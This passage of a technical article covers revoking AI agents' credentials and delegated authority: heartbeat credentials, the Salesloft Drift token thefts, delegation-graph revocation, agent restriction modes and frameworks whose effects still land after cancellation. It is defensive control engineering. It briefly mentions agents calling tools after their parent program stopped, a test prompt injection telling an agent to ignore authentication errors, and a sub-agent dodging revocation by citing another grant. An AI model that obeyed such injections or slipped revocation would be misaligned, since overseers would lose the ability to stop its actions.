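| Five agents, with a sudden burst of calls | 108 | 11 | 2,951 | 16 |

The first row follows directly from the settings. Tokens lasted 60 ticks, so an agent making 100 calls a tick made 6,000 calls before expiry. With a limit of 50 uses, it made 50 calls. With periodic checks, it made 2,400 calls, because the 23 ticks between checks and one tick of network delay added up to 24 ticks. The number for expiry in the third row is large because the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks, an extreme choice for a simulation that lasted 300.

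The second row is more useful to a company with slower agents, because it shows the limit on uses doing slightly worse than expiry. An agent that makes one call an hour would take 50 hours to use up 50 calls, so the credential should also have an expiry time. Somebody also has to keep the count outside the agent's control. If three services accept the same credential without sharing a count, the agent gets 50 uses at each. Even 50 payments could do serious harm, so a sensible limit for the purchasing agent might be one payment per credential.

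### Heartbeats, and services that cannot reach the issuer

A service may lose its connection to the authorization server during an outage, or may never have had one. Without a connection, it can't look up tokens, download revocation lists or receive revocation signals. It can still verify a self-contained token, but it will accept a revoked one until that token expires.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that stop working unless a parent keeps renewing them. The parent can be the company's own server or an agent that has started others. It divides time into short intervals, say of 10 seconds, and in each one signs a message containing the interval's number. This message is the heartbeat. An agent sends the latest heartbeat with its request and also signs a random challenge from the service. The service needs only its own clock and the parent's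 public key, which it saved earlier. It accepts the heartbeat if

current interval number − heartbeat's interval number ≤ W / Δ

where Δ is the length of an interval and W is the maximum age, here 30 seconds. To revoke the agent, the parent stops sending heartbeats. Suppose it sends its last one at 14:30:00, just before the manager's order. The service accepts that heartbeat during its own interval and the next three, and rejects it from 14:30:40. If the service's clock is up to ε seconds slow, the bound is

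exposure window ≤ W + Δ + ε

or 40 seconds plus the clock error.

This resembles the leases described earlier, except that the proof of renewal arrives with the agent's request, so the service can check it while offline. Suppose a warehouse loses its internet connection while an agent on site keeps ordering stock. If the parent also runs on site, staff can stop the parent there, and the ordering system will refuse the agent within about 40 seconds. If the parent runs at head office, the agent receives no more heartbeats and stops, even if nobody wanted it to.

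Deochake tested the scheme with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, which kept calling tools after he shut down the program that had started them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds he observed. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats only ended the agents' access sooner and did not change their behaviour. In another test, an injected instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent tried ten more calls after its access lapsed, and all failed.

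The paper reports a 90-fold improvement, which compares 40 seconds with an assumed one-hour token that services never look up. The improvement over a five-minute credential would be about eightfold, and a service that looked up every token would refuse the agent sooner than one that relied on heartbeats. In one test with three levels of agents, access lasted 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated bound of 8. Deochake didn't test a self-contained token that lasts 40 seconds, which would give roughly the same protection offline. The main advantage of heartbeats over such tokens is that the parent signs only one message per interval for all its agents. For a thousand agents, the messages amount to about 17 kilobytes a second.

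The scheme has several weaknesses:

- **Lost connections.** If heartbeats fail to arrive for about 40 seconds, legitimate agents stop too. In a simulation that lost 10 per cent of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused only 0.15 per cent of requests, but a real outage loses many in a row. The parent can prepare heartbeats in advance, at the cost of a longer exposure window if the agents already hold them.
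- **Slow clocks.** A service whose clock is 30 seconds slow accepts a revoked agent for up to 70 seconds. A fast clock causes wrongful refusals instead.
- **A stolen parent key.** A thief with this key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the company then has to contact every service to replace the public key.
- **Revoking one agent of several.** The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that agent alone. But all its agents receive the same heartbeat, so another agent could pass on a copy.
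- **Services that skip the check.** The paper suggests giving the underlying token a lifetime of, for example, 24 hours, because the heartbeat limits its use. A service that has not added the heartbeat check would accept the token all day.

### Credentials that these methods do not reach

All these methods work only if the issuer knows about the credential and the service checks it as intended. An API key is often a fixed string that never expires and that the provider accepts from anyone who presents it. If a developer has copied such a key into the purchasing agent's configuration, the key still works after the agent's grant is revoked. An administrator can disable every copy by deleting the key on the provider's platform, but someone must first know that the agent has it.

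If the purchasing agent and the payroll program log in to the bank under the same service account, the bank can't distinguish them. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also stop salary payments, so the company has to move payroll to a new account first. The agent keeps its access during the move, which lengthens the exposure window.

A tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, may hold its own tokens. The agent presents one token to the tool server, which presents another to, for example, an accounting service. Revoking the first token stops the agent from using the tool server, but the second remains valid. The tool server's scheduled jobs can still use it, as can anyone who steals it. To end this access, the manager also has to disconnect the tool server at the accounting service.

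### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, hackers used stolen tokens of this kind on a large scale. The tokens came from Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and customer data, so it held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the investigation by Google's threat intelligence group.

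- **8 August:** the earliest known theft of Salesforce data with the stolen tokens.
- **9 August:** the hackers opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through another integration, Drift Email, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*.
- **18 August:** the thefts from Salesforce continued until at least this date.
- **20 August:** Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate their old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the announcement did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Field Effect reports that Salesloft revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce that day.
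- **26 August:** Google published its findings.
- **28 August:** Google confirmed that the hackers had also stolen Drift Email tokens, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The data thefts through the Salesloft Drift integration may have affected more than 700 organisations, according to Google analyst Austin Larsen, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Google said the hackers did not exploit any fault in Salesforce's platform. Salesforce received valid tokens, so checking each token's signature or expiry more carefully would not have stopped the thefts. Revoking the tokens ended their use, but only 12 days after the first known theft, so a faster revocation method would have helped little compared with faster detection.

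The revocation on 20 August covered only the connections to Salesforce. Google separately revoked the affected Drift Email tokens and disabled that integration, and Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every other application connected to Drift. A customer could do this quickly only if it had a list of those applications. Salesforce also disabled all its integrations with Salesloft, which interrupted legitimate work along with any remaining misuse.

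The stolen data contained further credentials. The hackers searched it for Amazon cloud keys, VPN credentials and passwords for Snowflake, a data storage service. In a separate post, Larsen therefore urged customers to search their Salesforce records for keys and passwords and replace any they found. A customer whose records contained an Amazon key had to replace it at Amazon, because revoking the Drift token did not affect the key.

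## Revocation through chains of delegated agents

At 14:30 the manager revokes the grant that let the purchasing agent pay invoices and read the purchasing accounts. By then the agent has given its sub-agent permission to read the accounts, and the sub-agent may have passed it on. The manager revoked only one grant, so the company needs a rule for who else loses authority when that grant ends.

The rule should depend on the manager's reason for revoking. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) contrasts an employee who moves to another post with one who has abused his rights. The people the first employee gave permissions to should keep them, but the second employee's grants are suspect. Likewise, the manager may be replacing the purchasing agent with a newer one, or she may have discovered that somebody hijacked it.

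### Removing a grant, its consequences or a principal

In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified the ways database systems withdrew permissions. Cramer and colleagues restated the classification as step-by-step procedures, which apply equally well to agents.

To remove one grant without affecting anyone else's access, the system deletes the manager's grant to the purchasing agent. If the purchasing agent can then no longer delegate, the system also deletes the grants it issued and reissues them in the manager's name. This suits a planned replacement because the sub-agent can still read the accounts, now with permission directly from the manager.

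To remove everything derived from the grant, the system deletes the grant and then every grant made by a principal that has lost its right to delegate. It repeats the second step down the graph until no such grants remain. The sub-agent loses the permission it received from the purchasing agent but keeps any permissions the audit team gave it.

The manager also has to consider other grants to the purchasing agent. Suppose she had authorised a backup agent, which then gave the purchasing agent permission to pay invoices. A "weak" revocation leaves the backup agent's grant in place, so the purchasing agent can still pay, while a "strong" one removes it because the backup agent's authority comes from the manager. Even a strong revocation doesn't remove the audit team's grant to the sub-agent, since the audit team's authority doesn't come from her.

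Deleting a grant does not prevent somebody from issuing it again. A program that coordinates agents and retries failed handoffs could reissue it within a second. To bar the purchasing agent, the manager needs a negative authorization, a record that blocks grants to it. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, which grants the record blocks depends on how the system resolves conflicts. Under one option, whoever comes earlier in the delegation chain takes precedence, so the manager's record overrides any present or future grant from the backup agent, but not one from a principal whose authority is independent of hers.

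Bars issued by different principals can conflict. Cramer and colleagues found that Hagström's original definitions could grant a principal access even when every chain leading to it included someone who had barred it. They corrected the definition, then proved that deciding access under the corrected version is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Limiting the length of delegation chains or arranging the principals in a strict tree makes the problem manageable. A company could also avoid conflicts by letting only its root principal issue bars. The decision point would then ignore every grant to a barred agent.

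### VERA's rule

An ordinary withdrawal should end whatever depended on the grant and leave everything else running. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, express this as a calculation on the delegation graph, G. Each grant is an edge, an arrow from the principal that gives authority to the one that receives it. The roots are sources of authority that every service already trusts, such as the company itself. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a program can get to from a root by following the arrows. If somebody withdraws edge e, the agents that lose authority are

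lost(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

An agent belongs to this set exactly when every path to it from a root uses e. A program can find the set by searching the graph twice, once with e and once without, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents in Liu and colleagues' tests. This gives the same result as the weak form of removing everything derived from a grant. Liu and colleagues want agent software to adopt this rule in place of simpler ones that sometimes revoke too much and sometimes too little, and they do not claim that the mathematics is new.

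One common rule is a subtree cascade, which cuts off the agent at the end of the withdrawn edge and everything below it. Consider a graph in which C is a specialist agent that two others share:

- root → A → C → D
- root → B → C

If A withdraws its grant to C, no agent should lose authority, because C and D are both still reachable through B, but a subtree cascade cuts off both.

Another common rule follows the graph only within one organisation, because each organisation administers its own permissions. Now suppose that D belongs to a different organisation and that C has only one source of authority:

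- root → A → C → D

If A withdraws its grant to C, both C and D should lose authority. But the cascade stops at the organisation's boundary, so only C loses it, and D can keep acting for an organisation that has withdrawn its permission.

### Revoking two grants together

Two withdrawals can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In the graph with the shared specialist, withdrawing only A's grant to C leaves the path through B, and withdrawing only B's grant leaves the path through A. Each calculation on its own finds that nobody loses authority, and so does the union of the two. But if A and B both withdraw their grants, C has no path left, and neither does D. The program therefore has to remove the whole set of edges, R, before it searches again:

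lost(R) = reach(G) − reach(G without R)

This error could easily happen at the purchasing company. Suppose the manager and the audit team both withdraw their grants at 14:30, and different servers process the two revocation orders using copies of the graph from 14:29. The server processing the manager's order finds the audit team's path and doesn't revoke the sub-agent's access. The other server finds the manager's path and does the same, so the sub-agent keeps its access even though both grants have been withdrawn. Processing the orders one after the other on an up-to-date graph would also prevent this.

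Liu and colleagues measured the error in 200 random graphs of 80 agents, each with many shared agents. They withdrew two to four grants to the same agent at once, in about 40,000 combinations. Adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in 21 per cent of cases on average, and five agents in the worst case. The graphs were artificial, so the figure is weak evidence of how often companies would meet the problem. The problem is most likely to arise when somebody closes a whole project or responds to a stolen key, because they then withdraw many related grants at once.

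### The reconciling sub-agent

The purchasing company's graph has two paths to the sub-agent:

- company → manager → purchasing agent → sub-agent
- company → audit team → sub-agent

When the manager withdraws her grant to the purchasing agent, VERA's rule removes only the purchasing agent, because the sub-agent is still reachable through the audit team. The company has to run this calculation separately for each permission. If the audit team's grant covers the general ledger but not the purchasing accounts, the sub-agent loses access to the purchasing accounts.

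If the audit team's grant covers both, the sub-agent may keep running, but that does not settle whether it should finish the reconciliation it began for the manager. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for shared agents in which the system records which source of authority each piece of work relies on. If somebody withdraws that source, the work may continue only if the system moves it to another sufficient source in one indivisible step and keeps a receipt.

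The sub-agent should therefore stop the manager's reconciliation at 14:30 and continue its work for the audit team. If the audit team wants the reconciliation too, it can adopt the task under its own grant. That decision should come from a person or a rule set by the audit team, since the sub-agent could otherwise avoid any revocation by citing whichever grant remained. The company can tell the two kinds of work apart by the grant named in each decision record.

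The distinction also matters further down the chain. Suppose that the sub-agent, while working for the manager, let an agent at an outside accounting firm read the purchasing accounts. The manager's grant allowed this onward delegation, but the audit team's does not. VERA still finds a path from the company through the audit team and the sub-agent to the accounting firm, so the firm's agent would keep its access. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority that depends on a particular path needs a different calculation. The company could instead follow the "rests on" fields in its record of grants. The accounting firm's grant rests on the purchasing agent's grant to the sub-agent, which rests on the grant the manager revoked, so the firm's grant ends too.

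### What Liu and colleagues measured

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems. The 500 runs produced 2,000 signed delegation decisions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent, and in 8, agents from different organisations shared such an agent. The researchers then simulated withdrawing grants under different rules, 1,960 times per rule.

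| Rule | Withdrawals with the correct result | Shared agents correctly kept |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | All 1,960 | 320 of 320 |
| Subtree cascade | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |
| Revoking the agent itself | Not reported | 0 of 320 |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | Not reported |

The cascade within one organisation failed in all 880 cases where an agent elsewhere should have lost authority.

VERA was certain to get a perfect score, because the study used VERA's own rule to define the correct result. The 320 shared agents all had another source of authority, so a subtree cascade was equally certain to cut them off. These results show that the software implements its definition. The figures for the other rules are more useful, because they show that the choice of rule affects a large share of withdrawals once agents share specialists. But Liu and colleagues chose the workflows themselves, and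 the 20 repeats were deterministic, so 13 out of 25 is not an estimate of how common sharing is.

Better evidence on that question comes from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from the code, and 31 of them contained an agent or step with more than one parent. These graphs show only which steps can call which, and two steps that call the same specialist may both rely on a single grant. Steps evidently often share work, but how often the same agent receives independent grants remains unknown.

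### Convincing another organisation

The accounting firm can't simply inspect the purchasing company's delegation graph, and it may not want to accept the company's word on which of its agents have lost authority. In VERA, the organisation that issued a grant signs it, and so does the organisation that accepted it. When the company revokes a grant, it can send the firm a package that contains:

- a list of the agents that lose the permission and a list of those that keep it, which together must match a signed list of everyone who had it before
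- for each agent that keeps the permission, a path of signed and unrevoked grants from a root
- for each agent that loses it, all the grants that agent had accepted, in a list signed by its own organisation

The firm checks the signatures against public keys it already holds. It also checks that every unrevoked grant to a losing agent comes from another losing agent. Without the complete lists, the sender could leave out the audit team's grant and make it appear that the sub-agent had lost everything. Liu and colleagues tried 40 forgeries of this kind, and their program rejected them all.

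Checking a package for 2,000 agents took just under half a second. The firm would run this check once per revocation, not on every call. The package was still 69 per cent of the size of the full signed graph, so a company that wants to keep its internal structure private gains only a little.

All of this rests on three assumptions.

VERA works correctly only when one surviving path is enough to justify a permission. If the company requires both the manager and the finance director to authorise a payment, withdrawing either grant should end the permission, but VERA would let the agent continue under the other. Zhu and Wang handle this case by recording each combination of sources that would suffice. For instance, an agent might need grants from either the manager and the finance director together or the chief executive alone. If the manager withdraws, the agent keeps the permission only if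 the chief executive has granted it.

The graph must also be complete. If nobody recorded the audit team's grant, VERA would wrongly cut off the sub-agent. If the purchasing agent had pasted an API key into a message to another agent, the graph would not show the recipient's access, and the calculation could not find it.

Finally, Liu and colleagues don't explain how the revocation reaches the accounting firm. The firm keeps accepting the old grant until the package arrives. The purchasing company doesn't control the firm's servers, but it can limit the delay by giving outside agents only short-lived credentials.

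### A simpler cascade for OAuth

Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, propose a cascade that needs no calculation on a graph of grants. Ordinary OAuth revocation handles one token at a time. Their draft lets an administrator revoke an agent by its identifier, along with the agents below it:

1. The administrator's program sends a request to a new address on the authorization server, `/agent/revoke`, with its own access token.
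2. The request contains the agent's identifier, a reason and a cascade depth. A depth of 0 means this agent only, and −1 means no limit.
3. The request may also suspend the agent for a set number of seconds, or remove some permissions and keep others.
4. The server carries out the revocation and replies with the agents affected, the number of tokens revoked, any failures and a reference to the audit log.

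In the draft's example, an administrator reports a security incident and sets no limit on how far down the delegation chain the revocation goes. The server revokes one agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens, and reports these counts in its reply, whereas ordinary OAuth revocation returns only a status code.

However, the request has no field for specifying a grant. If the manager revoked the purchasing agent with a depth of −1, a server that followed the cascade literally would also cut off the sub-agent's work for the audit team. With a depth of 0, the sub-agent would keep the tokens it obtained through the purchasing agent. A depth of 1 would presumably cut off the sub-agent but leave the accounting firm's agent connected, even though the agents that gave it authority had lost theirs. The draft has no rule for agents with more than one source of authority.

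It is also unfinished. The security considerations section contains only "TBD". The text gives a count of the events that a server sends after a revocation but does not define their format, so an authorization server at another organisation would have no specified way to handle them. The example reply for an agent that doesn't exist uses status code 400, but the list of codes gives 404.

Chen and Su, who work at China Mobile, submitted the draft as individuals on 27 April 2026. The IETF has not endorsed it, and version 00 expires on 29 October 2026. A related proposal, IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), is also an individual draft. A company that wants to revoke agents by identifier today therefore has to use its own product's commands.

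### When to cut off too much

Precise revocation matters less in an emergency. If somebody has stolen the purchasing agent's key, the manager may not know which grants the thief has issued or whether the graph is complete. Wrongly interrupting a reconciliation might delay the audit team by an hour, while failing to revoke an agent could let it empty the account. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent, or every agent an organisation runs, is appropriate when a key is compromised.

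A subtree cascade wrongly cuts off more agents as the system grows. In random graphs of 100 agents, with two parents per new agent, it wrongly cut off about six agents per withdrawal. In the densest graphs of 2,000 agents, the average was about 80. If those agents run customer services or payroll, a manager might hesitate to order a withdrawal, and the harm from the delay could outweigh the benefit of the precision.

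A company can reduce this disruption by making the emergency cut easy to reverse. As Cramer and colleagues define it, a negative authorization leaves the grants below it on record but inactive. In the simplest case, the administrator can restore them all by removing that entry. The manager could bar the purchasing agent and everything below it at 14:30, then run VERA's calculation and restore the sub-agent's work for the audit team a few minutes later. She should not lift the whole bar, because that would also reactivate any grants the thief had issued.

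### Narrowing authority before revoking it

Often the manager has only a suspicion. An invoice looks odd, or a monitor reports that the agent has read a web page containing hidden instructions. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose reducing what an agent can do at this stage without revoking anything. They distinguish D, the permissions an agent has received through a particular chain of grants, from E, the ones it may use at the moment:

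E = D ∩ C ∩ K

C is the set of actions allowed in the current mode (normal, restricted or "jail") of that branch of the workflow. K is the set allowed by the rest of the policy, including the reported condition of the agent and of the agents above it. Since E is an intersection, a change in conditions can remove or restore permissions, but can never add one that the agent did not receive.

In the main example, a user delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which may read and write a resource. A monitor then reports that A is behaving abnormally. Under the policy, writing depends on A's condition but reading does not, so C can still read, but its next attempt to write fails even though its credential has not changed. The decision point also refuses the write if the record of A's condition is missing or too old.

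Restrictions can also travel up the chain. If C reads a malicious document, the policy puts C's branch into jail mode, where C might be allowed to read only approved diagnostic files. Any of B's actions that depend on that branch must be reassessed, but B's unrelated work continues.

At 14:25, the purchasing company's manager could use this to put the purchasing agent's branch into restricted mode, in which agents may read accounts but not pay invoices. If the odd invoice is genuine, she returns the branch to normal, and nobody has to reissue a grant or token. If it is fraudulent, she revokes the grant at 14:30. Between those times, the agent has made no payments through the company's enforcement points, except any that those points allowed using answers they had saved before 14:25.

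Each request must name the chain of grants it relies on, and an agent may not switch to another chain to escape a restriction. The sub-agent's requests for the audit team therefore continue, while its requests for the manager are subject to the restrictions on her branch. However, if the purchasing agent passed the malicious instructions on to the sub-agent, the sub-agent may be compromised too. Its own condition counts towards K on every chain, so the policy can also restrict its work for the audit team. VERA would not restrict that work, because the audit team's grant is still valid.

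Khan and Syed present no experiments, and their scheme depends on several other systems. Somebody must detect the problem and report it promptly. Somebody must also decide beforehand whose condition matters for which action, without making the rule so broad that it stops legitimate work or so narrow that it misses the danger. Jail mode only refuses requests, so confining the agent's program requires a separate sandbox. Because the credentials remain valid, a payment service that checks only tokens will not enforce the restriction.

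For that reason, a restriction should have a deadline by which the manager either lifts it or revokes the grant. Chen and Su's draft includes a timed suspension, but its wording implies that the agent's authority returns when the time runs out, even if nobody has investigated. It would be safer to revoke the grant automatically at the deadline unless the manager decides otherwise.

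## Work already under way when permission is withdrawn

Once the revocation has reached every check and credential, the purchasing agent can't start anything new under the manager's grant, but work it started earlier may continue. At 14:30 the company has a data export waiting in a queue and a $1,500 payment at the bank. How much the manager can still do about each depends on how far along it is.

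### One payment, stage by stage

The agent submitted the $1,500 payment to the bank at 14:29. The table lists the stages of the two minutes before that, with invented times, and shows what revoking permission during each stage would have done.

| Stage | Begins | What has happened | Effect of a revocation during this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 14:27:00 | The model has generated a payee and an amount | The decision point refuses the request, and there is nothing to undo |
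| Accepted | 14:27:01 | The decision point has allowed the payment, and the payment service has agreed to make it | The payment continues unless the service checks the grant again |
| Queued | 14:27:02 | The request is waiting in a queue on disk | A worker program can drop the request when it takes it from the queue, if it checks the grant |
| Running | 14:28:57 | A worker is preparing the transfer | A check at the commit point can still refuse it, but somebody may have to undo the preparations |
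| Committed | 14:29:00 | The bank has the payment | The company can only ask for the money back or make up for the payment in another way |

Zhu and Wang similarly distinguish between proposed, accepted and running tasks. They note that a system can often discard a proposed task, but an accepted one may already be in a durable queue, and a running one may have passed credentials to other programs. The later a revocation comes, the more places it therefore has to reach. Shutting down the purchasing agent at 14:28 would not have stopped the payment, because the request was already in the queue and could be processed without the agent.

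### The gap between checking and acting

A check shows only that the permission existed when the check was made. If the worker checks the grant 0.3 seconds before it hands the payment to the bank, and the manager revokes the grant in between, the payment still goes out. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. For a program that makes one payment a second with this delay, a revocation at a random moment has a 30 per cent chance of falling between a check and its payment.

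Checking later narrows the gap. At 3 milliseconds, the chance is 0.3 per cent. To close the gap completely, the service has to check and act in one indivisible step, as in Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization. One way is for the worker to take a lock, check the grant, hand over the payment and then release the lock. A revocation needs the same lock, so it either waits until the payment has gone out or comes first and makes the check fail.

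If the bank takes 20 seconds to reply, the lock makes the manager's revocation wait for 20 seconds, so the lock needs a time limit. When that limit passes without a reply, the company doesn't know whether the bank has received the payment. The worker should then use the payment's reference number to check with the bank, because sending the payment again under a new number might pay the supplier twice.

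### Why cancellation is only a request

An administrator who wants to stop work on another organisation's server usually has to ask that server to cancel it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can answer a tool call with a task identifier and do the work in the background, which suits long jobs such as converting a video or migrating a database. This feature, called Tasks, first appeared in the November 2025 specification and became an extension with the July 2026 version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

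Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a client asks to stop a task by sending a `tasks/cancel` request. The server must acknowledge the request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be "working" after the acknowledgement and may later finish as "completed". The client is allowed to delete all its stored information about the task as soon as it sends the request. A company that is revoking a permission should instead keep the task's identifier and keep checking its status until that status is final.

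Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams* documents an earlier rule, under which the receiver was supposed to try to stop the task but was required to mark it as cancelled. A task could therefore have the status "cancelled" while its work continued. The newer rule guarantees less, and the status is less likely to mislead.

Whether the work stops also depends on the tool's code. In the Model Context Protocol's C# development kit, a cancellation request triggers a signal that the kit passes to the running tool. If the tool checks for the signal between invoices, it will finish the current invoice and then stop, but if it never checks, it will run to the end.

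In A2A, too, a request to cancel a task may fail. The documentation for one client library, pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, warns that "Success is not guaranteed", because the task may have already finished or may not support cancellation. A server can also reject the request with an error if the task is not in a cancelable state.

In a small A2A toolkit from Coding Crashkurse, a cancelled task stays in the queue until a worker takes it out, and the worker checks for the cancellation before starting the task. The toolkit doesn't cancel queued tasks any sooner because two components might then change the same task at once. If the cancellation arrives while the task is running, the worker may mark the task as completed to save partial results, so a client that asked for a cancellation could receive a "completed" task.

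This design makes sense because the server may already have passed a commit point, or may be halfway through a change that would do harm if it stopped there, and the client can't know this. Cancellation is a sensible way to ask for an orderly stop. But a revocation has to work even if the server ignores the request, so the service that carries out payments must independently refuse the next one.

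### Effects that land after a stop

Agent frameworks have their own controls for stopping work. Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint from July 2026. The small test programs called no language model, so the results reflect the framework and not a model's choices. Each program wrote a line to a log at the point where a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Khan decided before each test what would count as a failure.

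He tested for four guarantees that a user would probably assume:

1. While a task waits for approval, none of its actions that need approval take effect.
2. An action that somebody rejects never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the task pauses and resumes.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further action of that task takes effect.

Khan inferred these from the names of the controls and the frameworks' documentation. No vendor formally promises them, and he describes the failures as mismatches with what users expect, not necessarily as bugs. In every framework that offers approval before an action, the approval pause failed to hold back some effects. The table gives the results for the other controls.

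| Framework | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout | Effect repeated on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | The timeout error came only after the effect | Not tested |

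The cancellation failures in the five Python frameworks came from tools running on worker threads. A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest, and Python has no safe way to interrupt one from outside. The framework stops waiting for the tool and reports the task as cancelled, but the thread keeps running and sends the payment. Python tools written as coroutines, which regularly hand control back to the program, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. Equivalent JavaScript code kept running after cancellation. Writing a tool in a different style could therefore break cancellation without the programmer noticing.

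The timeout results suggest that better behaviour is possible. The OpenAI kit doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the programmer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and taken effect. Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph had no built-in timeout for a whole run. Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program instead, so the results for these two frameworks are partly a test of that method.

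Both versions of LangGraph repeated effects because they restart a paused step from its beginning. For example, a step might pay a $500 deposit and then ask the manager to approve the balance. When she approves, the step starts again and pays a second deposit. If the task paused at 14:25 and resumed at 14:35, the second deposit would go out after the revocation, unless the payment service checked the grant again. LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, and a programmer can avoid the repeat by putting the deposit in its own earlier step. Three of the other frameworks store the results of finished work and don't repeat it.

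More robust software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records the result of each completed operation so a program can recover after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat any effects, but effects still occurred after a cancellation and after a timeout. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative. An operation that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped, while one that didn't report continued.

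Khan also collected 13 public reports of such failures from users. Six concerned repeated work and two concerned cancellation, including one in which a LlamaIndex program ran to completion after being cancelled. These reports show that the faults occur outside his tests, but not how often. The tests are good evidence despite having a single author, because they are short, involve no randomness and gave the same results in at least three computing environments. Later releases may behave differently from the versions he tested.

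### A gate outside the framework

Since the framework can lose control of its own threads, Khan puts the repair in a separate program, called SoundGate. The programmer adds a short wrapper, 22 lines in Python, and sends every tool's side effects through it. A payment then goes through these steps:

1. The wrapper submits the payment to the gate before doing anything. The submission contains the task's identifier, a key such as "pay invoice 7702", and whether the payment needs approval.
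2. If somebody has cancelled the task, the gate refuses.
3. If the gate has already released a payment with this key for this task, it refuses the new one as a duplicate.
4. If somebody has rejected this payment, the gate refuses.
5. If the payment needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides.
6. Otherwise the gate releases the payment, and only then does the wrapper send it to the bank.

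The second step is to fence off cancelled threads. A thread can keep computing after it is cancelled, but the gate rejects any payment it then submits. An approval that arrives after the cancellation does not release anything either.

The third step works only if the key stays the same each time the agent attempts the same payment. A new random key for each attempt would let duplicates through, as with the restored agents in *ACRFence*. Using one key for two different invoices would instead make the gate refuse the second invoice, which is inconvenient, but the company would notice it.

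When Khan reran the failures through the gate, it blocked them in all six frameworks. He also measured the delay on 20 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, which typically took 37 seconds each. The gate released all 20 changes the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change. For its decisions to survive a crash, the gate must save each one to disk before replying, which typically took 7 to 11 milliseconds in a separate load test. That delay is worth accepting for a company that pays invoices, because a gate that lost its record of earlier releases could allow a second payment.

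All of this works only if no side effect bypasses the gate. A tool that somebody forgot to wrap can still pay suppliers after a cancellation. Khan therefore also configured the operating system so that the agent's tools could connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error the first time it runs, and somebody can fix it. This doesn't cover effects that need no network connection. For example, a tool could save a payment file in a shared folder, and the bank's software could collect it at night. The company would have to restrict access to such folders separately.

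The wrapper must also fail closed, so an outage of the gate stops all the agent's payments.

### Combining the fence with the revocation

SoundGate's fence applies to a task, but the manager revoked a grant. Unless somebody also cancels the task, the gate as Khan describes it will still release payments that need no approval. If somebody cancels the task but leaves the grant in force, the agent can start a new task under a new identifier. The company's fence therefore has to check both the task and the epoch.

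A small gap also remains after the gate releases a payment. If the wrapper's thread stalls for a minute at that point, the payment can reach the bank a minute after a cancellation. The service that carries out the action can close this gap by checking the epoch when it commits the action. The company can build that check into its own payment service, but probably not into the bank's.

Zhu and Wang tested fences of this kind in a simulation where an effect was already scheduled when the stop came. The effect still went through in two runs with only a cancellation and in one where only the central record of authority had changed. In two runs where the receiving service also had a fence, it rejected the effect. It also did so after a restart and when an outdated process attempted the action. Seven runs of their own simulation can't establish how reliable the method is, but they illustrate why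 a central revocation needs a fence at the receiving service.

Services activate their fences against old work at different times, so the exposure window for work in progress lasts until the slowest service has done so, as with policy updates. Even after every fence is active, further evidence is needed to prove that no old work remains.

### The export and the bank payment

If somebody shuts down the purchasing agent at 14:31, the export scheduled for 02:00 stays in the queue. The agent's token expires at 15:20, but the export may still run because schedulers often start jobs with their own credentials, and revoking the agent's grant doesn't affect those.

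The queue entry should therefore name the grant that the export relies on. At 02:00 the worker queries the decision point, finds that the manager has revoked that grant, and drops the job. An administrator should also delete the entry during the afternoon, but the 02:00 check is still necessary because a retry or a restored backup could put the entry back. If the audit team needs the export, it can schedule a new one under its own grant.

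A long export needs a second permission check just before it delivers the data. If the export starts at 02:00 and takes 40 minutes, a revocation at 02:20 should still prevent the worker from sending the file.

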